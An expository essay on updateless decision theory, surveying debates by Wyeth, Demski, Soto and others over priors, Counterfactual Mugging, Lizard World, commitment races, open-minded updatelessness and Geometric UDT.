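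The danger is real, but an agent can be updateless about mathematics and still use a calculator, just as a fixed policy can depend on earlier tosses of a biased coin. If the agent has to bet on the parity of a digit and believes its calculator is usually right, its best policy is to bet on whatever the calculator shows. If a mistake in its early reasoning instead makes it certain that the calculator always gets parity wrong, its best policy under that prior is to bet against the calculator every time, even after losing every bet. Had it left some room for doubt, it would have chosen a policy that starts betting with the calculator after enough losses. Wyeth's objection is thus strongest when the agent's early self is both mistaken and certain, and the choice of prior matters more for an updateless agent than for one that updates.

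Wyeth's alternative is an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and, each time it considers making a commitment, uses everything it knows by then, including any mathematics it has learned. The resulting agent is usually called "Son of EDT". It should do well in Newcomb's problem if it anticipated the problem. It would commit to paying Omega if it expected the offer before it had calculated the digit of pi, but it would refuse if it first heard of the offer afterwards.

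He admits that his proposal has some of the same problems. The agent might start changing itself as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. EDT does not recommend its own use either, so the agent could go through a series of increasingly strange changes. He blames the first problem on whoever gives a new agent the means to modify itself, and suggests keeping the ability to undo the changes and restart the agent.

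One reply to his post cited work by the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who measure how inconsistent a person's credences are and show that Bayesian updating can reduce the inconsistency. This suggests that an agent could start with mistaken mathematical beliefs and repair them. Wyeth answered that the method requires consistent beliefs about how the evidence bears on the question. People have such beliefs when they estimate pi by scattering random points over a square and counting how many fall inside a circle. He doubted that they have them for the most powerful kinds of mathematical learning, where known or suspected theorems guide what to expect. The only worked-out method he knew for those was logical induction.

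Another commenter accepted much of the criticism but wanted to change who decides. In standard UDT, a single ignorant algorithm chooses the policy, and the agent that acts later only carries it out. The commenter preferred to treat the ignorant algorithm and the well-informed agent as two agents that may want different things. The informed agent would then decide when to take the ignorant one's advice, for example when it needs to coordinate with versions of itself in other situations. An agent that had calculated the digit of pi could then pay Omega and still ignore its early mistakes about mathematics. It would need a rule for telling these two kinds of case apart, and the commenter had not found a formulation that seemed satisfactory.

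## Choosing the prior, and how long to hold to it

An agent that updates can start with a poor prior and still end up choosing well, because evidence shifts its weights. A UDT agent can respond to evidence, as the agent betting on the biased coin did, but it never changes its original weights, so no observation will lower the weight of a world it weighted too heavily at the start.

### Paying for a world that never existed

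In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), which LessWrong lists as *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski describes an agent that pays Omega $100 in Counterfactual Mugging because it could have won $10,000 had the coin landed the other way. A week later Omega makes the same offer about the same toss, and says it will come back every week forever. Each payment has the same expected gain as the first, $4,950, so the agent never stops paying.

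Demski invites anyone comfortable with this to replace the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose the agent's prior assigns a weight of 0.5 to the digit being odd, but the digit is even. After 50 years the agent has paid Omega about $260,000. The digit could never have been odd, so the agent pays in every possible world for a gain that nobody receives. An updating agent with the same prior would calculate the digit and keep its money.

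Demski later said that this example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition, and that another, Lizard World, works better. In it, the agent's prior gives half its weight to a world of lizards who value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If their reward is worth more than Omega's deal, a UDT agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega, however much evidence it has that it is on Earth. Even if the prior gives the lizards' world a weight of only one in a thousand, a reward of about $5 million outweighs the $4,950 that the agent would gain on average from Omega.

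The same difficulty arose with No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. Demski makes the more general point that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, and that a broad prior will include many worlds like the lizards'.

One commenter replied that updating agents have this problem too. Someone who started with a high enough credence in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples would never eat one. Demski answered that evidence can lower an updating agent's credence in strange worlds, and its designers can correct its estimates of value directly. Neither remedy changes the weights in a UDT agent's prior. He seems right about the lizards, though updating wouldn't help with a god who leaves no evidence. Another commenter suggested that worlds rewarding an act might cancel out against worlds punishing it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the danger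 but did not expect everything to cancel.

### The trade-off between using information and ignoring it

Martín Soto describes a trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An agent that lets its choices depend on a fact can fit those choices to its circumstances. But its counterparts in other branches may then work against one another, and anyone who can predict the agent may exploit how it responds. If its choices never depend on the fact, it avoids these losses but can't use the fact where it would help. For example, an agent that acts on its knowledge of a digit of pi might win a quiz but lose a deal with Omega.

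An agent that foresaw both situations could do well in both by committing to use the digit in the quiz and ignore it with Omega. UDT1.1 would find this policy if its prior covered both cases. Soto worries that real agents can't foresee most of the situations they will face, or even most of the facts they might learn. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't help, because that decision would depend on all the facts, and others could exploit that.

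Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information or stay ignorant, because it reacts to news as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted this description but said that different priors lead to different answers about when a choice should depend on new information, and that the agent has to settle this question before it can tell whether its own prior is any good.

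A defender of UDT can say that a good prior allows for its own gaps. In a discussion titled *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, one participant agreed that this helps but argued that "eventually your prior needs to end", long before the agent knows enough to commit to anything forever.

An agent can also take an intermediate position, updating on some facts and not on others. Suppose Omega tosses two coins, A and B. An agent might update on both, on A alone, on B alone, or on neither. Updating on neither is the most updateless position and updating on both is the least. The positions form only a partial order, because we can't rank an agent that updates only on A against one that updates only on B. Each uses a fact that the other ignores. With ten facts there are 1,024 positions, and Soto doubts that any simple rule will pick out the right one.

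### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, because the other driver's best response is to swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) quotes an earlier post, *The Commitment Races problem*, which argues more generally that agents gain by committing before others do, so they may commit before they have thought enough to commit wisely.

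Suppose a driver gets 0 if only the other swerves, −1/2 if both swerve, −1 if she alone swerves, and −10 if they crash. Let x be her credence that the other driver has already committed to driving straight, and suppose that two uncommitted drivers both swerve. If she commits, her expected payoff is −10x. If she waits and responds to what she sees, it is −x − (1 − x)/2. Committing is better if x is below 1/19, or about 5%. If both drivers start with a credence below that, both commit and they crash.

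More thought before committing might not help her. If she concludes that the other driver will probably go straight, she will want to swerve, and an opponent who can predict her swerve will go straight. An updateless agent may therefore prefer to commit based on the vague opinions it starts with. Demski has described two such agents as racing to make the least informed decision.

Soto doubts that very intelligent agents would avoid such an obvious disaster, because greater intelligence makes only some tasks easier. It helps a player beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. Agents that get better at finding ways to cooperate also get better at finding ways to cheat. He is also unsure which agents would last longer. Those that stake everything on their prior may be ruined when it is wrong, while those that always update may lose most of what they have to agents that exploit them.

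A commenter under Soto's post proposed updating on every calculation but on no observation. Such an agent has no reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays Omega when the bet depends on a coin toss. It refuses to pay when the bet depends on a digit of pi that it has calculated, a loss the commenter was willing to accept. Soto answered that there may be no sharp line between learning by calculation and learning by observation. Other agents might also still gain by committing before they think. The proposal seems reasonable if bets on mathematics are rare, but it doesn't solve Lizard World, because the agent can learn that it is on Earth only by observation.

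### Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

Macé and colleagues deal with another kind of mistake, where the agent never thought of some possibility. They call an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent asks what prior it would have needed at the start to account for that possibility, and switches to the best policy under that prior. It doesn't condition the new prior on its observations, so it remains updateless.

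They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor who moves first, having correctly foreseen how she would respond to each move. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would respond to his driving straight by doing the same, and otherwise drives straight. A "crazy" predictor always drives straight. Let p be Alice's prior weight on the crazy type.

| Alice's response if the predictor drives straight | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Score |
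|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 0 (he swerves) | −10 (they crash) | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should swerve if p is above 1/10. Suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors, so in effect p is 0 and she plans to drive straight. Then she sees the predictor drive straight, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. If she decides that she should have given the two types equal weight, driving straight scores −5, and she swerves. If she decides the crazy type should have had a weight of 5%, she sticks to her plan, because a normal predictor would have foreseen it and swerved, and she crashes.

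A normal predictor can exploit this open-mindedness. If he foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, he drives straight to make her think of them, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues consider a second rule, under which she keeps her old plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit her. She then always drives straight, and at equal weights her expected payoff is −5. They show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the revised prior, and they prefer optimality. This seems right for Alice, since she would lose more by avoiding exploitation than by being exploited.

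Their rule needs a way to set the revised prior. One popular principle, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between the agent's old probabilities but doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility gets. Critics object that thinking of a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. Philosophers have studied a parallel question about agents that do update. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) ask whether such agents' beliefs converge on the truth.

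Open-mindedness of this kind doesn't help an agent that has thought of Lizard World and given it too much weight, because nothing new has occurred to it. In a comment on Demski's 2024 post, one of the proposal's authors said that the agent was also meant to be able to revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors. This would let the agent correct the weight it gives Lizard World, but it gives others another way to talk the agent out of a commitment. Macé and colleagues list three reasons an open-minded agent might choose to close its mind. Staying open may take too much computation, it may lead the agent to beliefs that it now rejects, or other agents may respond better to a fixed policy because they can predict it more easily.

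### Updating after a delay

According to LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, UDT works well in clearly defined problems that are likely under the agent's prior, but "in some senses, does not learn". One remedy in his 2024 post is to update late. If P0 is the agent's original prior, P1 is that prior updated on one week's evidence, P2 is the prior updated on two weeks' evidence, and so on, then under a condition Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent always follows UDT but uses later and later priors from this sequence.

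For example, the agent might always use the prior it would have had ten weeks ago. If Omega returns every week with the same coin, the agent pays ten times, losing $1,000 in total, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because its prior always predates the latest toss. The agent also eventually learns that it is on Earth and stops worrying about the lizards.

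An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning gives up dynamic consistency. In the first week it would want to bind itself to go on paying, and an updateless critic can say that it will later ignore a reason it once considered good. Demski doesn't insist on Eventual Learning as a rule of rationality. He replies that a reason under the prior is good only if the prior is good, and that an agent with a broad, ignorant prior might decide to change its own rule. The alternative is to keep ordinary UDT but choose a prior that limits how much other worlds depend on what the agent does in this one. Anyone who chose such a prior would have to explain why reality should be limited in the same way.

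Demski's main argument for letting the prior change begins with a designer who knows exactly what humans value and wants to build an AI that follows UDT. She might want to give it the human prior, but nobody can write that prior down. Suppose she has narrowed it to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster if the AI relied on it. She would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and use that one, not to act forever on an even mixture of the two. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

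Slepnev doubted that this required any departure from UDT. He imagined two envelopes. One contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. A UDT agent does the calculation if it has time and otherwise leaves both envelopes alone. It acts on the result without changing its prior.

### Nosy neighbours

Demski's answer to Slepnev uses two candidates for what humans value, puppies and rainbows, each with a weight of 0.5. In rainbow-world, people value rainbows, and an AI that fills the universe with them creates 100 units of value. In puppy-world, people value puppies, which are harder to make, so the AI can create only 90 units. The AI can tell within seconds which world it is in. If each candidate concerns only its own world, the best policy is to make whatever the people there value. But some values also concern what happens in other worlds. Diffractor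 discovered the problem this causes and named such values "nosy neighbours".

| Policy | Score if values concern only their own world | Score if values concern both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people in each world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, people who value rainbows get 100 from the rainbows in their own world and another 100 from the rainbows in puppy-world. The AI therefore makes rainbows everywhere, even when it knows that the people around it want puppies.

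The result is the same if only the rainbow values are nosy. Always making rainbows still scores 100, and making what people want still scores 95. So values that concern every world can decide what happens in a world where nobody holds them. They need less prior weight if more is at stake. If each world's rainbows were worth 1,000 to someone who valued rainbows, a weight of about 8.3% on the rainbow values would be enough to fill puppy-world with rainbows.

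Someone in one world can care about events in another that isn't actual, because a world can contain facts that describe another world, such as the result of a detailed simulation. Mathematics contains descriptions of both worlds, or close approximations to them, so anyone who cares about what happens in a Game of Life that nobody runs has nosy values. One could give such values a weight of zero, but Demski objects that human values may be nosy.

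### Bargaining between parts of the prior

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) replaces the weighted sum over hypotheses with a bargain between them, using a solution from the mathematician John Nash. As *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains, each party to a Nash bargain first works out the best it could do alone, which sets a "threat point". The parties then choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over that point.

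In Geometric UDT, the parties are parts of the agent's prior. The fallback is the policy b that an updating agent would follow. The agent chooses the policy f with the highest value of:

G(f) = the product, over all parts h of the prior, of [EU(f given h) − EU(b given h)]

It considers only policies that leave no part worse off than under b. (Without this restriction, as a commenter noted, two large losses would multiply into a large gain.)

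With nosy puppy and rainbow values, an updating AI makes puppies in puppy-world and rainbows in rainbow-world. The puppy hypothesis gets 90 and the rainbow hypothesis gets 100. Switching to rainbows everywhere would add 100 for the rainbow hypothesis but take 90 from the puppy hypothesis, so the AI doesn't switch. If puppies were easier to make in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world, each hypothesis might get 60 under this fallback and 100 if the AI swapped what it made in each world. Geometric UDT would then swap, because both hypotheses would gain 40.

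The chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one part without being worse for another. By a standard theorem, any such policy also maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, and calls the agent's original prior the "honest" one. In the nosy case, all four policies would tie under weights of 10/19 on puppies and 9/19 on rainbows, so the policy of making what each world's people want would be among the best.

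Slepnev objected that if neither set of values depends on which world is actual, there is no point in finding out, and the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agreed, provided that the even weights are the best statement of what we want. But if the weights express uncertainty about our true values, he would rather have a policy that we know is better by those values, whatever they are. Geometric UDT guarantees that no hypothesis does worse than it would under an agent that updates, but it gives no such guarantee relative to ordinary UDT. If our true values are nosy and favour rainbows, making rainbows everywhere is worth 200 and Geometric UDT's policy is worth 100. The advantage of Geometric UDT is that it avoids the case where we value puppies and get none.

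How the agent divides up its prior also matters. If the whole prior is a single part, G(f) is the expected utility of f minus a constant, and the agent follows ordinary UDT. If heads and tails are separate parts, the agent refuses to pay in Counterfactual Mugging. When every part can gain, though, even a very fine division doesn't seem to lead back to updating, contrary to Demski's 2026 suggestion that a fine enough one always does. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and on each side also gives $10,000 to an agent that would pay on the other. Each part gains $9,900 when the agent pays on both sides, so Geometric UDT pays even with the finest division, while an updating agent refuses.

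The choice of fallback can also change the answer. In his 2024 post, Demski considered an agent with $500 whom Omega approaches five times about the same coin. He set the threat point at $0 on both sides and maximised the product of the final amounts:

| Times the agent pays | Final amount on the lucky side | Final amount on the paying side | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
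| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

This agent pays twice and then stops, which may be close to what many people find reasonable. But if the fallback is what an updating agent would do, the paying side starts with $500 and can only lose, so the agent never pays. The compromise depends on a threat point that Geometric UDT doesn't use.

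Demski points out another weakness. If the prior includes a set of values and its exact opposite, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product can never rise above zero. The formula then gives the fallback the same score as a policy that is better by all the other values. He expects systems that learn from data to consider so many possible values that most have opposites. He suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that almost certainly includes human values, but he doesn't say how to choose the coalition. A designer who adopts Geometric UDT has to choose a division of the prior and a fallback, as well as the prior itself.

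### Updating until the agent knows enough

In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), Wyeth restates his objection to UDT in a form that doesn't depend on uncertainty about mathematics. He describes updatelessness as a kind of acausal bargaining, in which the agent accepts a loss in this universe (a "tax") for a hypothetical benefit in another. He argues that we should want the agents we build to update, at least until they are smarter and more knowledgeable than we are.

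His advice concerns what to build, so someone who thinks UDT is the right theory of rational choice could still accept it. Following the advice would prevent many of the mistakes in this section. An agent that updated for ten years before adopting UDT would give Lizard World almost no weight, provided it had seen good evidence of being on Earth. It would refuse Omega's offers about coins it had seen land during those ten years, but would pay when the coin landed later.

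The advice doesn't settle when the agent should stop updating. Soto holds that no agent ever knows enough to fix its prior for good, because there is always more to learn and the other agents it deals with may be growing more sophisticated too. Waiting is also risky in a commitment race, since a rival that commits during those ten years can exploit an agent that is still adjusting to what it sees.
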